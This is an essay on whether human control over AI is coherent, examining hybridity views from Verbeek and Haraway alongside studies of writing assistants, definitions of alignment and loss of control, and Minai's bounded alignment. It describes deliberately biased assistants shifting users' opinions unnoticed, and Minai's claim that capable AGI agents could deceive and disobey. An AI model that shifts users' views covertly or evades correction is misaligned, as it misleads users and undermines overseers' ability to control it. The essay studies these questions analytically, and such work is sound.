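# Human-technology hybridity and whether human control over AI is a coherent goal

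## What the hybridity argument says and what it is aimed at

Hybridity is the thesis that technologies are part of human perception, thought and action, or make them possible. Three writers developed its best-known versions. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that a technology in use helps shape both its user and the world the user experiences. Donna Haraway, an American theorist of science, used the cyborg, a being that combines organism and machine, as a political image. The British philosopher Andy Clark argues that a person's mind can literally include notebooks, phones and software. People who work on AI safety speak of humans controlling AI, of humans losing control of it, and of preserving human values. Such talk seems to require a human who is distinguishable from the AI. The hybridity argument is that if no such human exists, "human control over AI" does not name a goal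 that anyone could pursue.

### A letter written with an assistant

Suppose a woman is writing to her city council about a proposed ban on phones in schools. When she pauses mid-sentence to think, an AI assistant suggests the rest within two seconds. She reads the suggestion, finds nothing wrong with it and keeps it. By the third paragraph, the letter makes a point about teenage loneliness that she had not planned to make but now believes. The council's website then requires her to oversee the assistant's work by confirming that she has reviewed the text and that it reflects her own views. She rereads the letter and confirms, but some of the views she checked it against came from the assistant half an hour earlier.

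The woman is invented, but researchers have observed most of this happening. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. To find out how, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed 1,291 of those writing sessions and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions on screen. The writers had largely stopped producing ideas and begun judging the assistant's. The suggestions a person saw on a topic strongly predicted whether that topic appeared in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text the person had accepted. One participant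 had meant to write "more on the positives" of social media but, because the suggestions "weren't wrong", ended up writing about fake news, harassment and mental health.

These writers still felt in full control. They could edit or delete anything, and one said it was always possible to take back a suggestion they disagreed with. That is true, but being able to reject a sentence only helps a writer who still disagrees with it.

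A later and larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same drift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence, and warning them beforehand or afterward made no difference. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reported that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. However, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant and measured attitudes right after a short task. The experiments therefore show that an assistant can shift the standards by which its user would judge it, but not how much an ordinary assistant does so or how long the shift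 lasts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, notes a related worry that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI systems in critical sectors. It calls such possibilities highly speculative.

### Four terms and the human in each

*Alignment* means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Judging how well a system matches a set of values requires a way of finding out those values that does not depend on the system. This is hard in the case of the letter. If an assistant moves its user's opinions towards its own output, it will match her opinions better afterwards, and anyone who measured alignment by asking her would record an improvement.

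The *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts, and whose instructions or values it should follow. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction between an "entity", which sets goals, and a "system", which the entity deploys to achieve them. They add that the two can overlap to any degree. The everyday picture of a principal is simpler: a client gives instructions and a separate machine carries them out.

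*Human control* is the ability of people to determine, correct or stop what an AI system does. This definition assumes that whoever does the correcting is separate from what gets corrected. Chin and colleagues object that even long discussions of losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. Their definition shifts attention from the machine to what people want to get done. But it still requires someone to set the goals, and it has become unclear who set the goals of the letter.

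*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, whether it comes about suddenly or gradually. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for grave cases, in which systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reproduces this definition. Others use the term far more loosely, and on the loosest usage a chatbot that gets round a single guardrail counts. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said the term remains "poorly defined to date". *Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree and cites a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The scale runs from "deviation", meaning harm too small to have national consequences, through damage that is hard but not impossible to contain, to losses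 that are maximally severe and permanent. On all of these usages, there are people who have control, or could have had it, and an AI system that can get outside it.

Companies as well as philosophers use these terms, so if the terms are confused, the companies' safety policies are too. Chin and colleagues list Meta, Google DeepMind, NAVER and xAI among the companies whose safety policies deal with loss of control or with models that undermine human control.

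### The argument

The nearest recent statement of the suspicion comes from Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*. Worries about controlling AI, they write, "implicitly assume a separation between human cognition and artificial systems". They think this assumption becomes harder to hold as AI takes part in people's attention, reasoning and choices. Pushed as far as it will go, the suspicion turns into an argument with three premises:

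1. Technologies constitute human beings.
2. Nothing is separable from what constitutes it.
3. Control requires a controller separable from the thing under control.
4. So human control over AI is incoherent.

"Constitute" in premise 1 is stronger than "affect". The weather affects people without being part of what they are. According to premise 1, tools, media and machines help make a person the perceiver, thinker and agent she is, so taking them all away would leave somebody else, or perhaps nobody. Verbeek, Haraway and Clark support quite different versions of this claim.

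Premise 2 moves from a claim about what makes up a person to a claim about her boundaries. According to this premise, a person can't be separated from the technologies that make her up, just as a choir can't be separated from its singers. Premise 3 states an assumption that seems built into the vocabulary of alignment, that the one who steers is distinct from the thing being steered.

Getting from there to line 4 requires the further assumption that AI systems are among the technologies that constitute people. Showing that hammers or glasses constitute people would not be enough. Cases like the letter make this assumption plausible, because the assistant supplied some of the beliefs its user would need to judge it. "Separable" must also mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3, or the premises cannot be combined.

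Gutoreva and colleagues do not go as far as line 4, since they call the control problem tractable, which implies that its terms are meaningful. They hold that it is tractable only through "co-regulation", in which people and AI systems constrain each other, and they want co-regulation to preserve human oversight. They also concede that no one has directly validated their framework, and that claims they developed mainly with conversational language models in mind may not apply to other kinds of AI.

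### Incoherent, infeasible, undesirable

People who object to the goal of human control over AI may mean different things. To call control *incoherent* is to say that the phrase describes nothing that could exist, like "the town north of the North Pole", so no amount of money or engineering would help. To call it *infeasible* is to say that the idea makes sense but nobody can achieve it. Someone who calls it *undesirable* may think it is achievable and wish that people would not try.

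Gutoreva and colleagues make two complaints that are easy to confuse. In their abstract, they write that safety "cannot be achieved" by constraining an external system, which is a complaint about feasibility. A page later, they object that the control problem presupposes a separation that is ceasing to hold, which is closer to a claim that the goal of control is incoherent.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) makes a purer case for infeasibility. Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means agents that can cope with almost any situation, including very new ones. He argues that building powerful agents of this kind is inconsistent with complete alignment or near-total human control "even in principle". In his account, a safe agent must be obedient, reliable, honest and transparent, but a useful one also needs autonomy,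 creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning, which he thinks even a robot waiter would need. He reasons that no human can specify a goal completely enough to rule out every harmful way of reaching it, and that situations nobody planned for will keep arising, so the agent must work out its own sub-goals as it goes. But an agent imaginative enough to do that is also imaginative enough to deceive and disobey, and years of further learning may erode whatever good behaviour it had at first.

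On this view, the best people can get is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone who interacts with the agent or is affected by it. People expect about the same of well-behaved humans and trained animals. Minai's argument relies heavily on that comparison with living creatures, and his paper is a position paper with no experiments.

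Minai rules out only total human control, which he writes is by definition impossible over an autonomous agent. He thinks engineers can aim at a lesser degree of alignment, with some tolerance for correction, and he proposes ways to get it, such as teaching an agent ethical principles from the start of its training instead of adding them at the end. His "even in principle" is therefore not a charge of incoherence, because if control were a meaningless goal, a lesser degree of it would be meaningless too. His reasons are also the opposite of those in the hybridity argument, where control fails because the machine is too close to us. He expects AGI agents to be alien intelligences, with bodies, needs and perceptions so unlike ours that people may never understand what motivates them.

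Chin and colleagues mention another complaint, similar to infeasibility, that people never had control and so cannot lose it. They attribute this complaint to Lee (2021). It is a factual claim, and it can be true only if the word "control" has a meaning.

Chin and colleagues cite Nyholm (2022) for the complaint that control is undesirable. Nyholm observes that control over oneself is usually good but control over others can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI may not be good either. Vacek (2023) replied that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. The two disagree about how much control is right, but both assume that the question has an answer.

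Critics may object that human control over AI is infeasible, undesirable or incoherent, and these objections have different consequences. If control is infeasible, the sensible response is to lower the standard, as Minai does, or to leave certain machines unbuilt. If it is undesirable, people should give up some of the powers they claim. If it is incoherent, safety policies that promise it have no content, and neither do claims that it is infeasible or undesirable. A working example of human control would refute the claim that control is infeasible, but it would not persuade a critic who thinks the idea is incoherent, because that critic would first want to know what the example is an example of.

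### Three pictures of technology and society

The dispute is older than AI. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), Ibo van de Poel sorts its history into three views, all of which he still finds in current debates about AI.

On one view, technology is an *autonomous force* that develops by its own laws, is hardly open to human choice, and determines what society becomes. Van de Poel chiefly has in mind the philosophers Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, but enthusiasts hold this view as well as pessimists. Anyone who says that progress is inevitable and that we must all adapt is relying on it. Van de Poel finds it both in Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind and in calls for governments to spend heavily on AI before their competitors do.

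Another view is that technology is a *human construct*. People design technologies, could have designed them differently, and build values into them, intentionally or not. Langdon Winner's example was the concrete buildings and huge plazas built on American campuses around 1970 to defuse student demonstrations. This view underlies ethical guidelines for AI. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group, for example, asks designers to respect human autonomy and prevent harm.

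Van de Poel prefers *co-evolution*, in which neither side determines the other. Technologies become hard to change once institutions and economic interests have grown up around them, and they have consequences nobody foresaw. This creates a dilemma, which he takes from David Collingridge. People can steer a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know enough about its effects, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to steer. New technologies also create new moral situations in which society's values change, so those values are not a fixed standard for directing technological development. Van de Poel thinks co-evolution describes the facts better than its rivals, though he admits this is hard to demonstrate.

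Talk of losing control to AI draws largely on the picture of technology as an autonomous force. Talk of alignment draws largely on the picture of technology as a human construct, in which people already have their values and the task is to get them into the machine. Both pictures treat people and technology as separate, but they differ over which shapes the other. The hybridity argument is closest to co-evolution, but premise 1 is a stronger claim. Bees and flowers evolved together but remain separate organisms, whereas constitution would make the technology part of what the person is. Van de Poel's own recommendation is practical and stops short of that claim. He wants societies to introduce AI gradually, through small, guided trials like those medicine requires for new drugs, so that people can learn and adapt before the technology is too entrenched to change.

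## Verbeek: people and technologies shape each other

Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, comes close to asserting the first premise of the hybridity argument. He writes that a technology in use "helps to constitute the reality of" the person and the world it connects, rather than linking two things that were already complete. He calls this technological mediation. The idea grew out of the work of Don Ihde, the American philosopher who began postphenomenology, a school that studies how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world.

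### Six relations between a person and a technology

Many earlier philosophers wrote about technology as a single force. Ihde looked at particular technologies and asked what position each one takes when somebody uses it. In 1990 he distinguished four positions and gave each a schema, and Verbeek later added the last two in the table below. The arrow points at whatever the person is attending to. Brackets usually group things that work as a unit, but in the alterity and background rows they mark what the person is no longer attending to.

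| Relation | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I – technology) → world | glasses |
| Hermeneutic | I → (technology – world) | thermometer |
| Alterity | I → technology (– world) | cash machine |
| Background | I (– technology – world) | central heating |
| Cyborg | (I / technology) → world | cochlear implant |
| Composite intentionality | I → (technology → world) | radio telescope |

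Someone who wears glasses looks through them and soon forgets them, so they belong on her side of the arrow. A thermometer belongs on the other side, because she reads it to learn that it is freezing outside without feeling cold. To do this she has to know how to interpret the number ("hermeneutic" means concerned with interpretation). At a cash machine she deals with the machine itself, almost as she would with a clerk. Central heating runs while she does other things, and she thinks about it only when it stops.

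Even very simple technologies change what they convey. Ihde gives the example of a bathroom mirror in a 2012 symposium on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology* (Selinger introduces the symposium in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*). When a man faces another person, that person's right cheek is on his left. When he shaves at a mirror, his own right cheek appears on his right, and he learned to move the razor accordingly so long ago that he no longer notices.

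Verbeek's two additions extend Ihde's first two relations. Glasses can be taken off, but an implant merges with the body, and the person who hears with it is neither using a tool nor hearing unaided. Verbeek writes this cyborg relation with a slash in place of the dash. The other addition is *composite intentionality*. In phenomenology, *intentionality* means that experience is directed towards something, since people always see, fear or want something in particular. It is composite when a device has a directedness of its own, which adds to the user's. A radio telescope picks up radiation that no eye can see, software turns it into an image, and the astronomer looks at that image. Verbeek represents the device's directedness with a second arrow, inside the brackets. He uses the term in the sense of the Latin *intendere*, to direct, and grants that artifacts do not deliberately form intentions.

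The writing assistant used for the letter to the city council fits different rows of the table at different times. While the woman judges a suggestion, she treats it as another party's proposal, which is an alterity relation. Once she keeps the sentence, it becomes part of how she addresses the council, and she notices the assistant about as much as her keyboard.

### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's central example in *Moralizing Technology* is obstetric ultrasound. A probe sends high-frequency sound into the womb and a computer builds a picture from the echoes, so the parents see the fetus through a machine that detects what human senses cannot. Verbeek thinks that describing the result as a picture of something that was there all along leaves out most of what happens.

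Before ultrasound, people knew a fetus mainly by the size of the woman carrying it and the kicks she felt. On the screen it appears as a figure separate from her, which several people can look at together. Ihde remarks in Selinger's symposium that merely displaying the fetus gives it a larger part in its parents' lives. The fetus also becomes something like a patient, because the sonographer can measure it, compare the measurements with a norm, and judge it healthy or unhealthy months before birth.

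Ultrasound changes the parents too, by giving them a new responsibility. Parents used to learn of a serious congenital disease at the birth, without having decided anything about it. Parents who learn of it from a scan must decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Verbeek stresses that the scan doesn't force them to choose an abortion, but they do have to make a choice. Even parents who decline the scan have now decided not to know. As Verbeek points out, ultrasound's developers did not set out to build a diagnostic tool, let alone to change abortion practices, so their intentions can't fully explain the new responsibility.

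### A weak claim and a strong one

The example supports two claims, one much weaker than the other. The weaker claim is that technologies influence their users. Hardly anyone denies this, and much of Verbeek's 2013 text is a guide to applying it. He borrows a scheme from the design researcher Nynke Tromp, who sorts influences by how strong and how visible they are. Strong, visible influences are coercive, like a speed bump. Weak, visible ones are persuasive, like the beep that reminds a driver about her seat belt. Weak, hidden ones are seductive, like a coffee machine in a company's hallway that gets people chatting. Strong, hidden ones are decisive, like a building of several storeys without a lift, where people have to climb the stairs. By this scheme, the slanted writing assistants in the experiments on social media and the death penalty were seductive, because participants could refuse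 any suggestion and most noticed no bias.

The extent of this influence depends on the people who use the technology. Selinger recounts another of Verbeek's favourite examples, a couch whose velour reveals a stitched pattern as it wears, so that the owner grows fond of the couch and doesn't throw it out. Verbeek concedes that this works only where the culture already values such things. He compares it to a plastic coffee cup, which people will throw away if they think plastic is worthless but may keep if they prize it.

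In all these cases the user exists before the technology affects them, as a driver exists before reaching a speed bump. The strong claim denies something like this. It holds that user and technology do not exist *as such* before the relation between them, and "as such" can be read in two ways. If it means that nobody was there before the scan, the claim is false, because a woman with a job and a mortgage walked into the clinic. If it means that before the scan nobody had to decide about a diagnosis and no fetus was a patient, the claim is true, and the change matters greatly to the people concerned. But it is equally true that there is no buyer or seller before a sale, and we don't usually conclude that the two people didn't exist independently of it.

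Verbeek's wording fits the second reading better. He writes that sonograms help to shape what the unborn child is "for its parents" and what the parents are in relation to it. He could add that writing, medicine and contraception had already helped to shape the woman before she came for the scan, and that however far back one goes, one never finds a person unshaped by technology. This is the best case for the strong claim, and it seems right. But it shows only that every person has been shaped by some technologies. A woman whom writing and contraception helped to shape can still be new to the scanner, or to a chatbot, and not yet shaped by it.

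Verbeek is not consistent about how new people's entanglement with technology is. In the Dutch essay *Techniek en de grens van de mens* ("Technology and the limit of the human"), he sets out three approaches, externality, mediation and transhumanism, which differ in how much entanglement they see. He prefers mediation because it best explains what he calls the new human condition, in which people *no longer* shape their existence autonomously. In the 2013 text, however, entanglement with technology "has in fact always been a central characteristic of human existence". This difference matters for AI because, if people have always been hybrids, then the people who stopped trains and recalled faulty cars were hybrids too, and their hybridity did not make those feats unintelligible.

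### The boundary that "does not exist"

Verbeek best supports the hybridity argument early in the 2013 text, where he says that ethicists can't defend a boundary between humans and technologies when the philosophy of technology has shown that "this boundary does not exist". He is rejecting the role many people expect ethicists to play, that of a border guard who inspects each new technology and decides whether to let it in.

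Verbeek still distinguishes people from technologies, although that sentence, read alone, seems to leave no separate human who could be in control. He had explained his view more carefully a year earlier, when he replied to his critics in Selinger's symposium. There he describes humans and things as "distinct, but never separated", and says that it remains very relevant to distinguish between them. He rejects their "radical separation" into active, intending subjects and mute objects. Read with this reply, the 2013 sentence denies that people and technologies belong to two separate domains with a boundary to defend, but not that a woman and a scanner are different things. Anyone who argues from Verbeek that human control is incoherent has to explain why control requires more than this distinction.

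In 2013 Verbeek criticises what he calls the model of a struggle, in which humanity defends itself against technology. In another Dutch essay he describes the fear behind this model. Subjects may touch objects to use them, but if they get any closer, people may become the objects of technology, and technology may begin to develop by its own dynamic as if it were a subject. Verbeek calls this thinking a "purity ideology" (*zuiverheidsideologie*) that hides how thoroughly people and technologies are already mixed. His description fits one fear of losing control. But even if that fear comes from a poor picture of the world, it may be right about a particular machine. Verbeek himself, in 2013, asks his readers to recognise that technological developments have "their own dynamics".

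He argues against the struggle model by comparing treating technology as a threat to people with passing moral judgement on gravity or language. It makes little sense to be against either, he writes, because "they simply form the basis of our existence".

Gravity and language are an odd pair here because nobody made gravity or can change it, while people change languages all the time, sometimes by decree. If a government bans a minority language from its schools, a parent who fights the ban is objecting to a decision that could have been different, not to language itself. AI systems resemble the ban in this respect, since companies choose to build them, choose how to train them and can withdraw them. Even the comparison with gravity doesn't fully support Verbeek's point, because people still limit the harm gravity can do, for example by requiring handrails in building codes.

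Verbeek accepts most of this. In the same passage he says that not all of technology's roles are equally desirable, and a few pages later he says that people can still reject a technology. He objects to the struggle model only because it "might not be the most productive" one for people who want to change a bad arrangement. So the analogy counts against opposing technology as such. People who want AI to stay under human control rarely oppose technology as such, and many of them build AI professionally.

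If there is any struggle between people and technology, Verbeek thinks it resembles the one Heidegger saw in Van Gogh's painting of peasant shoes, between the pigment and the shoes that appear in it. The paint does not oppress the shoes, because each depends on the other. The comparison suits spectacles better than a machine that acts, since paint stays where the painter put it. Verbeek recommends that people govern technology rather than try to control it, but by control he means steering technology from a position outside it.

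### Who acts when someone uses a technology?

Verbeek's critics have mostly attacked his account of agency, the capacity to act and to answer for what one does. He thinks people and technologies are so entangled that moral agency must belong to the combination. In his view, when someone fires a gun, the agent is the shooter and the gun together, rather than either one alone.

Verbeek wrote that binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners share in intentionality because they help to shape new experiences. In Selinger's symposium, Martin Peterson, a philosopher then at Eindhoven University of Technology, replied by rewriting the passage with "mountains" in place of technologies. The Matterhorn gives climbers experiences they could not have had otherwise. It even has a direction of a sort, since its north face is the hardest to climb. If morally relevant intentionality requires nothing more,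 then mountains have it too, which Peterson regards as absurd.

Verbeek replied that Peterson had misread him. He held that things do not have moral intentions, but that they help to shape people's intentions by mediating how people perceive the world. He also rejected the idea that only the human intentions behind a device can make it morally significant, and cited ultrasound again. This is a fair defence of the scanner, but it does not answer the Matterhorn objection, because a mountain shapes experience just as a thermometer does. The same reply suggests a better answer. Verbeek says that understanding what ultrasound does to parents gives it an "intentional future", since designers can then change it. Nobody can redesign the Matterhorn. But on this answer technology is of special moral interest because of what people can do to it, and they need enough distance from the scanner to see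 what it does and alter it.

Peterson also questioned Verbeek's claim that placing agency in the combination of person and gun takes nothing away from human responsibility. He could make sense of this only by counting two agents for a single shot, the shooter and the shooter-with-gun. Verbeek replied that he meant something simpler, that a person can admit a technology mediated her action and still take responsibility for it. For this she needs freedom, which he defines as the ability to relate to the things that shape her. He contrasts this with autonomy, the absence of outside influence, which nobody has. Peterson called the definition of freedom Newspeak, after the official language in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Verbeek traced it to Isaiah Berlin and Michel Foucault.

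Ibo van de Poel, who prefers the co-evolution picture of technology and society, was more sympathetic. He agreed with most of Verbeek's practical advice, and he thought the redefinition of freedom showed convincingly that people can be moral agents in a world full of technology. But he objected to assuming that what is true of the combination is also true of its parts. A person can think, but that doesn't mean her leg can. He also argued that a thing can matter morally without being an agent. Laws and social structures shape what people do, and people can judge them good or bad without supposing that they act. Brey (2014) reaches a similar position in what he calls structural ethics. He gives artifacts important moral roles but no moral agency, because calling them agents obscures how much they differ from human agents.

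Verbeek replied to van de Poel that having a share in agency does not make a thing an agent. He added that humans do not have moral agency by themselves either. Their disagreement is partly about words, but not when it concerns responsibility, because there Verbeek distinguishes people from technologies. Van de Poel quotes him as saying that technologies cannot bear moral responsibility, whereas users and designers can.

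In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues apply the objection to AI. They examine Verbeek alongside the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Deborah Johnson, and find that all three tend to include the behaviour of computers in their concept of moral agency. Fritz and colleagues would reserve the words "agent" and "agency" for human beings. They want any account of people working with computers to distinguish the entities involved, the ways each causes things, and the relations between them. Otherwise, they argue, the account will do justice neither to human responsibility nor to the moral significance of what the computer does.

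The writer and her assistant produced the letter together. But if the paragraph on teenage loneliness turns out to be misleading, the council will want to know whether she made the point up, whether the assistant supplied it, and whether its makers had tuned it to favour one side. The council would learn none of this from being told that the combination wrote the letter. Verbeek could respond that the concepts are easier to separate than the contributions, and that the woman herself may be unable to say which thoughts were hers. That is a difficulty for her, but it was less of one for the researchers who studied such assistants, because they could measure an assistant's average contribution even though the writers could not feel it.

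### Verbeek on AI since 2020

Verbeek later became rector magnificus, the academic head, of the University of Amsterdam, where he lectured on ChatGPT in 2023. According to the UvA Teaching & Learning Centre's *AI and education at the UvA*, the lecture built on his 2020 argument that people should learn how to deal with AI rather than accept or reject it. Much of the lecture concerned practical matters such as exams and the value of degrees. He also warned that ChatGPT's output seems to come from a human being when it does not.

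He applied mediation theory to the larger question, arguing that AI "is not opposed to humans" but connects them to the world around them and helps them understand it and act in it. He granted that AI looks like an "artificial agent" taking over human tasks, which is why people tend to see it as a competitor. He compared this with the arrival of writing, when people feared they would no longer be able to store anything in their heads.

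This moves AI out of the table's alterity row, where people relate to it as a quasi-person, and puts it among the things people perceive and act through. That fits a chatbot that answers when asked. It is less convincing for a system that edits code or sends messages for hours while its user is asleep, because she isn't perceiving or doing anything through it. She finds out afterwards what it did, much as she would with an employee. Verbeek's schema for composite intentionality comes closest to this case, because its second arrow runs from the technology to the world, but he devised it for instruments that show people things.

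Searches in English and Dutch found nothing by Verbeek on AI alignment, but they did not cover his academic papers since 2020. According to the UvA Teaching & Learning Centre's report of the lecture, he came closest to the subject when he said, with a laugh, that people and AI each need to learn how the other makes sense of the world. An alignment researcher could agree with that remark, which also describes people and AI as two parties who may misunderstand each other.

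## Haraway: the cyborg as a political claim about boundaries

Like Verbeek, Haraway thinks technologies help make people what they are, but she is more interested in who gains power when they do. Verbeek and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg have disagreed about that question. Haraway borrowed the cyborg, her figure for the mixture of human and technology, from two scientists who were thinking about astronauts.

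### A word for self-regulation

In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) proposed adapting astronauts to space instead of enclosing them in an earthlike environment. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land. Human bodies already keep their temperature and blood pressure steady without conscious effort. Clynes and Kline coined "cyborg" for an organism with added devices that extend this automatic regulation to new environments.

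In one of their examples, a sensor measures blood pressure, and a device compares the reading with a reference value suited to conditions in space and releases a dose of a drug based on the difference. Pumps small enough to implant under the skin already existed, and the article included a photograph of a 220-gram rat carrying one.

The cyborg began as a proposal about control. An astronaut who had to keep adjusting equipment to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine", whereas automatic regulation would free him to explore and think. The pump would work as part of his body, yet Clynes and Kline could still say what controlled what. The pump would regulate his blood pressure, and somebody would have to work out the right value beforehand.

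The person in control might not be the astronaut. Clynes and Kline feared that a man who became psychotic on a long voyage would refuse medication because he did not believe he was ill, so they wanted a crewmate or people on earth to be able to trigger the drug remotely. A cyborg with the machine inside him could therefore control his own voyage or be controlled by someone else.

### The manifesto and its three boundaries

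Haraway trained as a biologist. After Ronald Reagan's election, the journal *Socialist Review* asked her and other writers for five pages each on the future of socialist feminism. Many of her political friends saw the cyborg as wholly bad, and she wrote from the position they despised. The essay appeared in 1985, and she republished it in a 1991 book as *A Cyborg Manifesto*. In *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise*, published in The Yale Review, Meghan O'Gieblyn remarks that the essay, which Haraway called blasphemous, has become almost holy writ in feminist theory.

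Haraway calls the essay an "ironic political myth". She uses "irony" to mean holding incompatible things together because all of them are necessary and true. She describes the cyborg as a creature of social reality as well as fiction, so "myth" here does not mean falsehood.

The myth starts from three boundaries that she thinks had broken down by the late twentieth century:

- **Human and animal.** Neither language, tool use nor social behaviour convincingly separates people from other animals any more.
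- **Organism and machine.** Older machines did not move or design themselves. Newer ones have made it unclear what develops by itself and what somebody designs from outside.
- **Physical and non-physical.** Microelectronic machines are everywhere, are hard to see, and seem to consist of nothing but signals.

Haraway later became dissatisfied with her treatment of the physical and the non-physical. In an interview that Nicholas Gane published as *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (2006), she insisted that the virtual is material and depends on mining, manufacturing and migrant labour.

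The boundary between organism and machine matters most for the hybridity argument. Haraway writes in the manifesto that "There is no fundamental, ontological separation in our formal knowledge of machine and organism," where "ontological" means concerning what things are. Her claim is about formal knowledge, though it seems to establish nearly everything the hybridity argument needs. Biologists and engineers had come to describe both bodies and machines as systems that process information, but sharing a description doesn't make them the same kind of thing. Haraway told Gane that people really do live as information systems now, but that this is not the only thing they are.

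### Control across blurred boundaries

Haraway calls the new form of power the *informatics of domination*. She presents it in a two-column chart, with "comfortable old hierarchical dominations" on the left and "scary new networks" on the right. Labour gives way to robotics, mind to artificial intelligence, and perfection to optimisation. In the last row, white capitalist patriarchy gives way to the informatics of domination.

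Haraway argues that once experts describe everything as coded information, they can take any system apart and connect any component to any other, and they can treat human beings as components too. She expects those in power to manage interfaces and rates of flow, and to care less about whole persons. They would discuss childbearing, for instance, in the language of population control. Communications technology lets companies scatter jobs across the world and still supervise them, while the jobs become as insecure as women's jobs have long been. Haraway says the technologies made this arrangement possible but did not cause it.

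Haraway's account is a problem for the hybridity argument, which holds that control stops making sense once people and machines are no longer separable. In the informatics of domination, control gets stronger as the boundary weakens, because a manager who treats workers and machines as parts of one system can adjust both. These managers are as merged with technology as anyone else, yet they have a great deal of control, though mostly over other people. Her account therefore gives a reason to doubt that hybridity by itself makes control impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can control an advanced AI system.

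Haraway sees both domination and possibility in the world of the cyborg. From one perspective, she writes, this world amounts to "the final imposition of a grid of control", completed by Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme. From another, it might be a world in which people do not fear their kinship with animals and machines, and can live with partial and contradictory identities. She wants her readers to see both at once, because each perspective reveals dominations and possibilities that are unimaginable from the other. A reader who saw only control would overlook what workers and protesters can do with the same machines, while one who saw only kinship could easily forget to ask who owns them.

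Haraway calls the cyborg the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, and hopes it will be unfaithful to its origins, as such offspring often are. One of her examples is her own life. The Soviet launch of Sputnik changed American policy on science education, which made it possible for "an Irish Catholic girl" to take a PhD in biology. The policy was designed to produce loyal technocrats, but it also produced large numbers of dissidents. One policy with unintended results is weak evidence for her hope, and she seems to know it, since she told Gane that the hope in a manifesto is "a kind of act of faith". She also complained that many readers thought she favoured the informatics of domination, when she had been describing a nightmare.

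### Always hybrid, or hybrid by now

In Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), the host introduced Haraway as someone who had told us decades ago that "we were never separate from technology". The manifesto makes a narrower claim than this common reading suggests. Haraway writes that we are cyborgs "by the late twentieth century", and she contrasts the machines of her time with those built before cybernetics, the science of feedback and control.

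Gane asked Haraway whether she had meant that humans have always been machines. She said no, and that she disliked the story that "it's always been this way". She thinks the cyborg has a fairly recent history that could start in the late nineteenth century, in the 1930s, or during or after the Second World War. The cyborg depends on information, which she thinks people shouldn't treat as having existed everywhere and at all times. Clark, who calls people natural-born cyborgs, puts the beginning much further back.

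In her later work, Haraway argues that humans have always lived in partnership with other beings and things, which does not imply that they have always been cyborgs. She told Gane that even *Homo erectus* lived through such relations, though these "aren't always about machines, much less information technologies". Her broader term for these partners is *companion species*. Timeto (2021), in *Becoming-with in a compost society*, writes, with reference to Haraway, that human and nonhuman beings have always been companion species. Haraway's *When Species Meet* (2008) opens with the claim that "we have never been human", as a reviewer notes in *After Species Meet*. The phrase adapts the French sociologist Bruno Latour's claim that we have never been modern. This goes further than the manifesto because it rules out any period when humans were complete on their own.

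If people have always been cyborgs, the hybridity argument faces the same objection as with Verbeek, that hybrids have controlled machines all along. If people instead became cyborgs at some point in the last 150 years, and control stopped making sense when they did, then it made sense before and people have lost it. "Loss of control" would be a fair description of what happened to them, but the argument was supposed to show that such phrases are confused.

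Haraway does not want to recover an earlier state. She writes that we cannot go back "ideologically or materially" and that the cyborg would not recognise the Garden of Eden.

### Responsible for boundaries

Haraway comes closest to the question of human control near the end of the manifesto. She writes that the machine is "us, our processes, an aspect of our embodiment," not an "it" for people to animate, worship and dominate. She continues: "We can be responsible for machines; they do not dominate or threaten us ..."

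Haraway rejects both mastery over the machine and fear of it, since both treat the machine as an outsider, either a servant or an enemy. But she keeps the idea of responsibility, which requires someone to bear it. To answer for a machine, a person has to be able to find out what it does, judge it, and act on that judgement. "The machine is us" need not mean that person and machine are strictly identical, which would make it hard to say who was answering for what. It can mean that the machine is part of us in the way a pianist's hands are part of her, and she is still responsible for the wrong notes she plays.

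Responsibility does not always involve control, since a minister can take responsibility for a blunder by officials she has never met. Haraway means a more active kind of responsibility. Early in the manifesto, she argues for taking pleasure in the confusion of boundaries and responsibility for their construction. At the end, she says that taking responsibility means refusing "a demonology of technology" and doing the skilled work of rebuilding the boundaries of daily life, which includes "both building and destroying machines". People who can destroy a machine can stop it, and the ability to stop an AI system is part of what human control means. One of her models of a cyborg society is the Livermore Action Group, an anti-nuclear coalition that wanted to convert weapons laboratories to other purposes.

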